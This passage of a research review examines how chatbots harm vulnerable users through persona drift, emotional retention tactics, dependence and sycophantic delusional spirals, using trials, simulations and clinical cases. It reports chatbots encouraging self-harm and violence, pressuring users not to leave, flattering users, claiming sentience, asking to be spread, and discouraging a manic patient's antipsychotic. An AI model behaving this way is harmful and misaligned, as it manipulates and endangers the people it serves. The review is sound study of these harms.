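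At the end of 2025, Allen judged that terrorist chatbots were "more a spectre than a reality". A user still had to find one and choose to keep talking to it, and the platform could take it down. But such chatbots are technically easy to build. Criminals have already built chatbots for fraud, and a man in Massachusetts made three sexually explicit ones that impersonated a woman he was stalking and told strangers where to find her.

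Allen (2025) argues in *You Talkin’ to Me?* that the likelier danger in the near term is an ordinary chatbot that reflects a lonely person's grievances back until they harden. If Allen is right, this amplification deserves more attention than recruitment by design. Hall proposes a new offence of making or supplying a program specifically designed to stir up hatred. In *Response to the 2023 annual report*, the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood (2025), agreed to consider his recommendation as part of the government's wider plans for AI legislation. Such an offence could cover someone who wrote a character to recruit people, but it would do little about a character that nobody designed for that purpose.

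### Characters that drift

The lighthouse spirit that asked Daniel to stop taking his sister's calls is a character of that kind. When a model gradually moves away from the character it started with, researchers call it persona drift. This can happen when the model is acting as a plain assistant as well as when it is role-playing.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured drift inside three openly available models. As a model writes, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which researchers can record. Lu and colleagues had each model answer the same 240 questions in 275 different roles, averaged the activations for each role, and looked for the direction in which these averages differed most. In all three models, fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, and reviewers and consultants were at the other. The model's normal assistant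 character was very close to the consultants' end. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the normal character's activations and the average for all the roles.

To test whether the axis affected behavior, the researchers changed the activations directly. Pushing a model a little away from the assistant end made it more likely to take on another character entirely and stop identifying as an AI. Pushing it further often made it speak in a mystical, theatrical style.

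They then tracked how models' character shifted during ordinary conversations. Models stayed near their normal character when users asked coding and how-to questions, but drifted from it when users made emotional disclosures or asked about the model's own inner workings. Daniel might well do both in one night, talking about his sister and then asking the chatbot whether it ever gets lonely. In one test, Llama 3.3 70B drifted steadily while talking to a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. When the researchers kept the activations within their normal range along the axis, models gave fewer harmful replies and lost none of their measured abilities.

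One explanation for drift is that the instructions at the start of a conversation lose influence as it gets longer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews work by Li and colleagues, who found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation and suggested that a model pays less attention to its original instructions as more text follows them. Other studies in the review found that models stop applying a user's constraints and return to their default manner. Both this and the opposite movement that Lu and colleagues found, away from the default, could happen if recent text gradually outweighs older text. After a week in the lighthouse, nearly all the text in the model's context is about the spirit.

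*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes another explanation, from the blogger Nostalgebraist, who argues that developers trained models to play an assistant but left much of its personality undefined. The model then fills the gaps with patterns from human writing and from its later training. Lu and colleagues offer some support for this. They compared one of their models with its version from before assistant training and found that the main differences between characters were nearly identical in both. They conclude that assistant training only loosely ties a model to the character that developers want.

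If this is right, we should often see chatbots ask for freedom or beg not to be switched off, because captives and machines in stories do so and a chatbot that drifts into either role is likely to copy them. The "spiral" personas that have asked users to spread them are an example. However, Lu and colleagues measured only how far a model had moved from its normal character, and a model can move far from that character without pursuing a goal.

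### Does a drifted character have goals?

Some would say that the spirit has no goals, and that the model is completing a story in which a spirit whose light is fading asks for help. The request is no more the model's own than Lady Macbeth's ambitions are the actor's. On this view, calling the request a "goal" leads people to look for a hidden schemer when they should look at the text that made the request a likely next line.

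Others think that stable, repeated pursuit is enough to count as having a goal. If the spirit keeps returning to the sister's calls, finds new arguments when Daniel resists and drops subjects that don't help, then the best way to predict what it will do next is to assume that it wants him to stop answering the phone. We credit people with goals on much the same basis. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) makes a related argument about character. A persona that drifts gradually may still have a continuous psychology, just as an adult is continuous with a very different child. The spirit's absence on Monday therefore doesn't prove that there is no spirit on Sunday.

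The two views predict mostly the same behavior in Daniel's log, including the repetition, since characters in stories are persistent too. Their predictions differ when the story no longer supports the aim. Suppose Daniel says that he is finished with the lighthouse and wants help planning his week, which includes lunch with his sister. If the model was only completing a story, it should now help him book a table, because it has a new text to complete. If something more durable is driving its behavior, it might suggest that he looks tired and should cancel. Evidence for the second view would be the model pursuing the same real-world aim by new means, in a conversation that gives it no fictional reason to do so.

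A single suggestion to cancel the lunch would prove nothing, because assistants sometimes tell tired people to rest. Researchers would have to run the conversation many times, with and without the week of stories, and compare how often the chatbot discourages the lunch. They could also rewrite the plot so that calling the sister makes the light stronger. A model following the story should then urge Daniel to call her.

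*The Assistant Axis* suggests another version of this test, in which researchers could hold the model's activations in their normal range and see whether the pressure on Daniel stops. If it does, the aim probably belonged to the character the model had drifted into. If the model is back in its usual assistant character by this measure and still discourages the lunch, the story explanation becomes much harder to defend.

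*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) uses a similar method to study what happens to a model's identity when a persona is no longer in its top-level instructions but remains visible in the conversation. In one exchange, the model seemed to resume speaking as the persona after a direct contradiction, and the paper tests separately whether such recoveries are real. The same method could show whether a persona's aim survives this change, if researchers tracked what the model tried to get the user to do as well as who it claimed to be.

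Even if the aim clearly survived after Daniel left the lighthouse, the argument might not end. A defender of the story view could say that the model was now completing a longer story, since fiction also contains machines that pretend to be ordinary assistants while they wait for their chance. The result would be easier to interpret if the aim reliably disappeared when he left, because there would then be little reason to describe it as a goal that the model had outside the fiction.

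Daniel's sister gets no reply either way, but a company trying to prevent this would need to know whether the chatbot keeps pursuing its goal after it leaves the story. If it stops, the chatbot could step out of character whenever a request concerns the user's real life. If it continues in the assistant's ordinary voice, stepping out of character could make things worse, because Daniel would have more reason to trust the advice.

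## How chatbots win trust and crowd out other people

Recruiters usually win someone's trust before they ask for anything, and many then try to separate that person from friends who might object. A chatbot could have both effects without any aim, just by being pleasant and easy to reach.

Discussions of this topic often confuse three outcomes. A person can enjoy talking to a chatbot. They can depend on it, wanting it back and feeling worse without it. They can also lose human contact by seeing their friends less or asking less of them. These outcomes don't always occur together. Someone might enjoy late-night chats and still meet a friend for lunch every week, or find the chats dull by now but be unable to sleep without one.

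### What each design feature contributes

Constant availability looks like the most important feature, because Daniel's friends are asleep at one in the morning. But none of the trials described here varied it separately, so nobody knows how much it contributes.

Mirroring is almost as hard to isolate. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that chatbots echo the mood of a user's messages and often the user's beliefs too. The closest experiments concern sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. When people could choose between response styles, most picked the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

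*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of affection and memory in a chatbot. The researchers, mainly at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, had 2,028 British adults talk to a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They changed the model's activations, much as Lu and colleagues did along the Assistant Axis, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to openly relationship-seeking. The warmer versions joked, expressed feelings, claimed life experiences and revealed more about themselves over time. The researchers also randomly assigned whether each person discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model could use their earlier chats.

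On 100-point scales, people who talked to the warm versions felt about 10 points more understood than people who talked to the cold ones, and 6 points sadder when conversations ended. They were also slightly more comfortable sharing personal information. Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth and fell when the model became too effusive. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 existing models on the same warmth scale, and the typical 2025 release was a little over halfway from their unmodified model to that peak.

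Giving the model a memory barely changed most measures of liking and dependence, although participants could easily tell whether it remembered them and saw a remembering model as slightly more of a friend. This is weak support for the common claim that memory deepens attachment. Warmth alone may make people feel known, since participants rated warm models as more personalised even when those models had no memory. Still, a month of short chats gives a model much less to remember than a year of nightly ones.

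Voice seems to hold people's attention longer. Fang and colleagues, a team from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, through text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice. People averaged about six minutes a day with the expressive voice and just over four with text. For a given amount of use, both voice groups ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text group, but these benefits faded among heavier users. The researchers also instructed the voice versions to behave differently, so sound alone may not explain the results.

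### Liking a chatbot less and missing it more

Liking and dependence moved in different directions during Kirk and colleagues' trial. In the first session, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points because ratings fell for the warm models and rose for the cold ones. People never rated the warm models as more helpful.

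Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and it grew faster with warm models. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it may be ordinary sadness about that loss. But participants also felt less understood over the same weeks, which we would not expect from a deepening friendship. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model.

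Kirk and colleagues also found that about 23% of individual participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as an early signal of dependence. They estimate that one extra person would show this pattern for every 11 who had personal conversations with a warm model instead of political ones with a cold model. The pattern is a change in ratings, not a diagnosis, and the participants were drawn from the general population, not people in crisis.

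Dependence is probably the more worrying of the two for steering. If Daniel merely enjoys the chatbot, he can ignore the letter and talk about something else, but if he dreads losing the chatbot, a hint that it is disappointed in him could influence him much more. None of these trials tested whether dependent users are easier to steer.

### Keeping people who say goodbye

Some AI companions pressure users to stay when they try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They found farewells in 11% to 23% of conversations on three systems, and more often in long conversations.

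They then tested six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers read the replies. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon, or hinted at something the user would miss. Others claimed to need the user, and some narrated grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and is run as a public benefit corporation, never used such a tactic.

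De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie either wished them well or used one of five tactics to keep them talking. On average, people stayed for another 16 seconds after the plain farewell, 98 seconds after Jessie said it had one more thing to say, and 42 seconds after Jessie said it existed solely for them.

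Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message. Across all the tactics, anger led people to send more messages, because they wrote back to object. Guilt and enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite.

These extra seconds show that a chatbot can override a small decision, but they do not show liking, dependence or a loss of human contact. The participants were paid and had known Jessie for only a quarter of an hour, and guilt might work much better on someone who has confided in the same companion for months. However, a later experiment found that the tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to quit, so a company that relied on them might lose customers.

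Testing an app from the outside can't establish who introduced the aim of keeping the user. The operator is the natural guess, because the apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, and the one built for wellbeing behaved differently. But a clingy farewell could also come from a character's author or from the model itself.

### Do people see less of each other?

The clearest evidence that chatbots displace human contact comes from people who mostly used one for work and errands. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group reported more in-person contact and became slightly less lonely, by a tenth of a standard deviation. The difference in loneliness was still there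 two weeks after the experiment ended.

Some participants said they had started asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. If that is the mechanism, a chatbot can separate people without criticizing their friends, by answering questions that would otherwise have started a conversation.

The effect was small, and general wellbeing did not change. Participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, though correcting for this gave similar results. Participants also had to be willing to give up ChatGPT for $40 a week. People who felt they couldn't manage without it, the users who matter most here, would probably have refused.

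Trials that added a chatbot to people's lives mostly found no such effect. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to the companion Replika or playing word games. They found no difference between the groups in loneliness or social health. Kirk and colleagues found that warm models neither helped nor harmed people's social health over a month. Ten minutes a day can't displace much, so these results don't contradict the findings of Zhao and colleagues, who took away a habit people already had.

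Fang and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But they randomised the voice and the topic, while participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may just have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one made people lonelier than not using one.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At that point, heavier chatbot users spent less time with people in person and had lower wellbeing. The researchers asked about time with people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether the chatbot replaced company or filled an existing gap. People who talked to chatbots most intensively at the start used them more for companionship a year later, even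 after allowing for how many had originally come for companionship.

Ibrahim and colleagues provide the best experimental hint of how rapport with a chatbot might distance people from each other. After three weeks with a sycophantic AI, people were nearly as likely to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, perhaps because friends who sometimes disagree had started to seem like hard work.

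| Study | Liking | Dependence | Human contact or loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm models started ahead, then lost most of their lead | Higher with warm models | No effect of warmth |
| Fang and colleagues | Not a main outcome | Higher among heavier users | Heavier users lonelier and less sociable |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Most people preferred sycophancy | More willing to seek the AI's advice | Less satisfied with human interaction |
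| Guingrich and Graziano | Not a main outcome | Not a main outcome | No overall effect |
| Zhao and colleagues | Not a main outcome | No clear change in problematic use | More contact and less loneliness after stopping |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not a main outcome | Heavy use tended to continue | Heavier users saw people less |

### What happens with users in crisis

Most participants in these trials were not in crisis, but *Who's in Charge?*, the Anthropic-led study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, included many people who were. A small model first removed conversations with no bearing on the question, such as routine coding. A larger one then rated the rest, from none to severe, for three risks: that the user would come away with a false picture of reality, leave moral judgements to Claude, or leave important personal actions to it. It also rated four conditions that might make these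 risks worse: vulnerability, attachment, reliance and treating Claude as an authority. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

Sharma and colleagues call these risks "disempowerment potential" because they could rarely see what users did afterwards. A severe risk of distorted reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300), and the other two severe risks were rarer. Severe vulnerability was more common, at about one in 300. At these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have roughly 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted reality and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

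The most vulnerable users often had several crises at once, such as a bereavement together with debt, abuse or suicidal thoughts. Vulnerable users mostly still had some human support, though it had gaps. About a quarter of the people who relied heavily on Claude had no working support left. Some dismissed therapy or family as useless, and some avoided help that Claude had recommended. Others were distressed about message limits or about losing a conversation. Their separation from other people may have begun long before they used a chatbot, which then made it easier to bear. A user in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion users, described the sadness of venting to an AI because "it feels like I have no one else".

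Taken together, the three risks became more common as vulnerability increased. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief or acted against their own values were most strongly linked to attachment and to treating Claude as an authority. That fits the recruiter's sequence, in which trust comes before influence. However, the same model rated both the conditions and the risks from the same text, so an alarming conversation might have scored high on everything. Sharma and colleagues also saw each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether anyone had withdrawn from friends over time.

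### How much companions help

AI companions seem to relieve loneliness for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), an earlier study De Freitas co-wrote, people talked to a companion every day for a week and felt less lonely after each session. On most days they were also less lonely than a control group, although loneliness fell over the week there too. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), talking to a companion has relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger.

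Relief after a chat may not last. Kirk and colleagues found that warm models lifted people's mood in the moment, but the effect shrank over the month and their mental health did not improve. The SmarterArticles blog post *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week University of British Columbia trial with nearly 300 new students. Students who texted a fellow student became less lonely, while those who talked to a supportive AI companion did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* points out that the student pairs had met briefly in person, which may have given them an advantage.

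Purpose-built systems have a better record. The same review mentions a six-week study in which a wellness companion app improved students' wellbeing compared with students who did not get it. Another review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, describes the evidence as strongest for structured therapy chatbots, at least for short-term symptoms, and as emerging or preliminary for companions. It also reports that researchers have documented dependence and displacement in some groups of users, but have not measured how much of either chatbots cause across the population.

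Some users credit a companion chatbot with preventing their suicide. Fang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Maples and colleagues, on students who used chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-3 model, as evidence that chatbots may help prevent suicide. These accounts are a good reason not to cut people off from a companion abruptly. But they are weak evidence that chatbots save lives, because people can't know what they would have done without the chatbot, and researchers can't survey users who died by suicide.

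## How repeated agreement turns a worry into a firm belief

Once people trust a chatbot, they may start to treat its agreement as evidence. Suppose Daniel wonders whether the hospital is hiding a mistake in his sister's care. He thinks it unlikely, but he mentions it to the chatbot, which tells him he is right to ask and lists some ways that hospitals conceal errors. The next night he remembers a nurse who wouldn't meet his eye, and the chatbot says that would fit a cover-up. By the end of the week he assumes there was a cover-up and wants to know who ordered it. By then the chatbot is basing its replies on six nights of text that treat the cover-up as real.

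*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes feedback loops of this kind between chatbots and users. The title borrows the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. A delusion is a false belief held firmly despite strong evidence against it. The same loop can strengthen a bizarre worry or a reasonable one like Daniel's, which is not a delusion because hospitals do sometimes hide mistakes.

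### How much ten agreeing replies should count

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. We write the belief as odds and multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the belief is true divided by its probability if the belief is false.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Daniel starts out 5% sure of a cover-up, which is odds of 1 to 19. He assumes the chatbot would agree with him 90% of the time if he were right and 60% of the time if he were wrong. Each agreeing reply then has a likelihood ratio of 90/60, or 1.5, and after ten of them his odds are

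1/19 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 3.0, or about 75%.

If he knew that the chatbot agreed with everybody, he would expect it to agree whether or not his worry was true. The likelihood ratio would be 1, and he would stay at 5%.

| Agreeing replies | Daniel assumes a ratio of 1.5 | He knows it agrees with 95% of false ideas and all true ones | He knows it always agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 29% | 6% | 5% |
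| 10 | 75% | 8% | 5% |
| 20 | 99% | 13% | 5% |

Daniel overrates the chatbot's judgement, and he also counts its ten replies as if they came from ten people. If the chatbot is repeating its first opinion, he should count that opinion once, which would raise his confidence from 5% to about 7%.

A chatbot's agreement may also be least reliable when the user is sad. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, of the Oxford Internet Institute, trained five models to answer more warmly and compared them with the originals on factual and medical questions. The warm versions' error rate was about 7 percentage points higher on plain questions, 11 points higher when the user suggested a wrong answer, and 12 points higher when the user mentioned feeling sad. Two models trained to be cold did about as well as the originals or better,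 so the warmth seems to be responsible. The tests used single questions with checkable answers, which are very different from a week of talk about a cover-up. But people in the affection trial felt better understood by warm models, so a grieving user may trust a warm chatbot more when its agreement is less reliable.

### Why careful reasoning is not enough

It would be comforting if only careless people made Daniel's mistakes. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly. She wants to know which of two claims is true, say that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous, and she starts at 50% for each. A conversation has 100 rounds:

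1. The user voices one of the two opinions, choosing each with a probability equal to her current confidence in it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing toward the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
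4. The user updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Each fact has a likelihood ratio of 3/5 divided by 2/5, which is again 1.5, so the user becomes 99% sure of the false claim once she has heard 12 more facts for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral. They ran 10,000 conversations at each of 11 values of π to see how often it happened.

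An impartial chatbot almost never led users to a firm false belief. This was significantly more common when π, the rate of sycophancy, was 0.1. When π was 1, it happened to half of all users, because the chatbot reinforced whichever opinion they had voiced first. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that leading models were sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time. They also tested a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled fewer people than the sycophantic chatbot at every rate above zero, so agreement does harm beyond that of false information.

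The simulated chatbot chooses each reply only to please the user in the current round. The user's firm belief is a by-product of those replies, since the chatbot has no aim of convincing anyone.

Making the chatbot truthful helps but doesn't solve the problem. Only 40% of the facts in this model favour the false claim, but a chatbot that draws two facts will get at least one that does 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). A user who voices the false claim to a fully sycophantic chatbot will therefore usually hear a true fact that supports the claim. Daniel's chatbot could do the same using only genuine news reports about hospitals that covered up errors.

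The researchers then warned the user that the chatbot might be flattering her, and she estimated how often it did so as the conversation went on. She went wrong much less often than the unwarned user, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, she still went wrong more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 0.5, the flattery became easy to spot. Truthful chatbots misled warned users more than chatbots that made things up, probably because a biased selection of true facts is harder to detect.

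The phrase "ideal Bayesians" in the title can mislead. The first user accounts for most of the damage, and she reasons perfectly but from a false assumption about the chatbot. An informed user, who has an accurate model of the chatbot and starts from even odds, will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. In the paper's model, then, a warning that people fully take into account removes most of the danger.

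Real people may not fully take in that a chatbot is flattering them. Chandra and colleagues mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling. The user in the model also has no friends, doctors or newspapers, so the model is a poor description of most people, though it better fits somebody who talks only to a chatbot.

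### Who keeps the belief going

The best record of real delusional spirals comes from 19 people who gave researchers their chat logs, which contained 391,562 messages. Many belonged to a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do and had a language model apply them to every message. The model's labels matched those of the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

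More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy. The chatbots gave the user or their ideas grand significance in 37.5% of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Users voiced suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm in just over half of these cases and encouraged or facilitated it in about a tenth. Users voiced violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the paper gives two different figures for how often the chatbots encouraged these thoughts, 33% and 17%.

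Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of ordinary users, so the 70% is hard to interpret. Their definition of sycophancy includes summing up what the user has just said, which counsellors do all the time. The participants volunteered because they felt harmed. Most of the chats whose model is known were with GPT-4o, and OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to that model.

Much of the same team then asked who was influencing whom. In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), Mehta, Moore and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the logs. Each time either side endorses a delusion, its influence on later messages jumps and then fades:

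log-odds that the next message endorses a delusion = baseline + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here z₁ is the accumulated influence of the speaker's own earlier delusional messages, and z₂ is that of the other side's. Both fade exponentially, and β sets how strongly each one counts.

| Influence | Strength (β) | Half-life, in turns | Average effect on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
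| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but the effect is mostly gone after two turns. The chatbot's influence on the user starts weaker but lasts longer. The largest average effect by far is the chatbot's influence on its own later messages, at 1.09, which corresponds to roughly tripling the odds. The statistical model fitted the logs significantly worse when the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user.

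Sycophancy, the usual explanation for these spirals, leaves out this last kind of influence. A chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, and tends to stay consistent with them. If Daniel says on Sunday that he was probably imagining things, a purely sycophantic chatbot would agree, but one that also stays consistent with six nights of its own replies might tell him not to doubt himself.

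This evidence is about timing, and Mehta and colleagues say it does not prove causation. Something outside the chat, such as a sleepless week, could affect both what a user writes and how the chatbot replies. Some of the apparent influence of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones may also just reflect both sides staying on the same subject.

### Where agreement becomes steering

The chatbot is mostly amplifying what the user brings to the conversation. Daniel brought up the hospital himself, and the simulated user always speaks first. In the Claude conversations that Anthropic studied, serious distortions also usually began with something the user already believed. But chatbots seldom just agree. Moore and colleagues often saw them rephrase and extend a user's idea, then tell the user that they were unique and that their thoughts or actions had enormous implications.

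In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) hypothesize that three chatbot behaviors combine in an "amplification spiral". A chatbot mirrors the user's wording, validates what they say without checking it against reality, and generates new material from their personal history and ideas. Unlike most friends, it can also continue the conversation indefinitely. The review mentions a 47-year-old man with no previous mental illness who spent more than 300 hours talking to a chatbot. There is some evidence for each behavior, but nobody has shown that the three together produce delusions.

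A chatbot can go from amplifying a user's beliefs to steering them when it generates new material. In a case from the review, a man asked ChatGPT to search a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. The suspicion was his, but ChatGPT reportedly said it found references to his mother, an ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. When his mother got angry with him for switching off a shared printer, ChatGPT suggested that her reaction fitted someone "protecting a surveillance asset". If he had not already accused her, which could only be checked in the full log, ChatGPT introduced the idea that she was his enemy.

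The additions to look for are an explanation, an enemy and a special role for the user. Recruiters supply the same things when they give someone's pain a meaning and offer them a part to play. Daniel came up with the idea that "the hospital is hiding something" himself, but the chatbot would be adding its own ideas if it said that the nurse altered the chart and that only he can expose her.

The story about the nurse can't be more likely than the vague suspicion, because it requires both that the hospital is hiding something and that the nurse altered the chart. The extra detail should make Daniel less sure, though detail usually makes a story more convincing. If he ends up 75% sure of the detailed version, he has accepted new claims as well as become more confident in his original suspicion. Someone reading the log could list each claim in the final story and note who made it first.

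Doctors' case reports contain both patterns. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that coded messages online were guiding him on a mission. He began spending most evenings with a chatbot only after he had started treatment, so at least his belief in the mission did not come from the chatbot.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports a case centered on grief, in which a woman with no history of psychosis came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The wish was presumably hers, but according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, the chatbot mentioned "digital resurrection tools" that could create a version of a person that felt real. Unless she had raised that idea first, the chatbot supplied the explanation that made her wish seem possible.

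*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) draws on the transcript of a patient's conversation with ChatGPT. The patient, a man in his thirties, had taken psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine and then slept about five hours in six nights. He asked ChatGPT whether he had "completed life". It told him that he had finished the first level of enlightenment and was joining "a lineage of artists, prophets, weirdos, and genius misfits". The grandiose idea was his, but ChatGPT built on it by giving him a role. ChatGPT also gave some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to quit his job without a plan, but it discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed. He refused the drug, partly because of that advice.

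### Would the illness have developed anyway?

All these patients had other reasons to become ill. Shah and Morrin think drugs are the likelier cause in their case. UCSF's *"You're not crazy," the chatbot reassured the young woman* (2026) notes that the bereaved woman had several risk factors. In *Digital Echo Chambers* (2026), Aquilina describes a 13-year-old whose chatbot suggested she had supernatural powers. But she arrived at hospital with a fever and total insomnia, and doctors investigated her for physical illness. *Playing with the dials of belief* lists sleeplessness, isolation, stimulants and earlier signs of psychosis among the recurring features of reported cases.

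People have also long built new technology into their delusions. A 1919 paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, and later delusions featured radio and television. On this view, chatbots change what a delusion is about without causing it. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, more than half a million people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But in a group that large, many people would be psychotic in any given week without a chatbot. Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026) point out in *Speaking to No One* that the figure doesn't show whether the distress came before or after the chatbot use. Mania also keeps people awake and talking, so a 300-hour conversation could be a symptom of it.

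This objection is strongest against the claim that chatbots make healthy people psychotic. Augustin and colleagues say that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. Some patients had no psychiatric history, but they may have had an unnoticed vulnerability. *Delusions by design?* says it is unclear whether psychosis can arise this way in people who have no such vulnerability.

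The objection is much weaker against the claim that chatbots make an existing illness worse. Whatever caused the manic patient's illness, ChatGPT's advice contributed to his refusing treatment for it. In Denmark, researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, they found 38 patients whose chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences, most often worsening delusions, which affected 11 of them. Doctors' notes can't show what caused what either, and they miss patients whose doctors never asked about chatbots. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who worked on the study, still argues in Aarhus University's *New research* that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The computer scientist Stevie Chancellor says in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the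 Divine* that AI can start the downward spiral but doesn't create the biological conditions for it.

Because it would be unethical to assign people to a chatbot that encourages delusions, a company could instead give a less sycophantic model to a random half of its users a few months early. If the illness would have developed anyway, and just as severely, the two halves should have the same number of psychiatric emergencies. Detecting a fall of one-tenth from a rate of 0.07% would take roughly two million people in each group, a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. Measuring the outcome would be harder. Researchers couldn't just count alarming messages, because a flattering chatbot may draw more of them out of people who were already ill. They would need hospital records and users' consent to link them.

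Clinics that treat people at high risk of psychosis could run a smaller study, recording sleep, drug use and chatbot use every week before anyone becomes ill, to see which changes first. A relapse after someone goes back to a chatbot is also some evidence that the chatbot may have contributed. The bereaved woman did relapse, but by then she had stopped her antipsychotic and restarted prescription stimulants.

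Researchers can also replay old conversations through other models. After he recovered, the manic patient gave a different model the same prompt, and it suggested that he speak to a doctor. Systematic replays, starting where each user first voiced a suspicion, would show how much of the explanation, the enemy and the role depended on the particular chatbot. They couldn't show whether the user would have listened to a better chatbot.

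## Cases in which a chatbot gave a user a task

Once a chatbot has given a user an enemy and a role, it can easily give them a task. If Daniel believes that only he can expose the nurse, he will want to know what to do about her. In a few documented cases, a chatbot answered that kind of question and the person acted on the answer.

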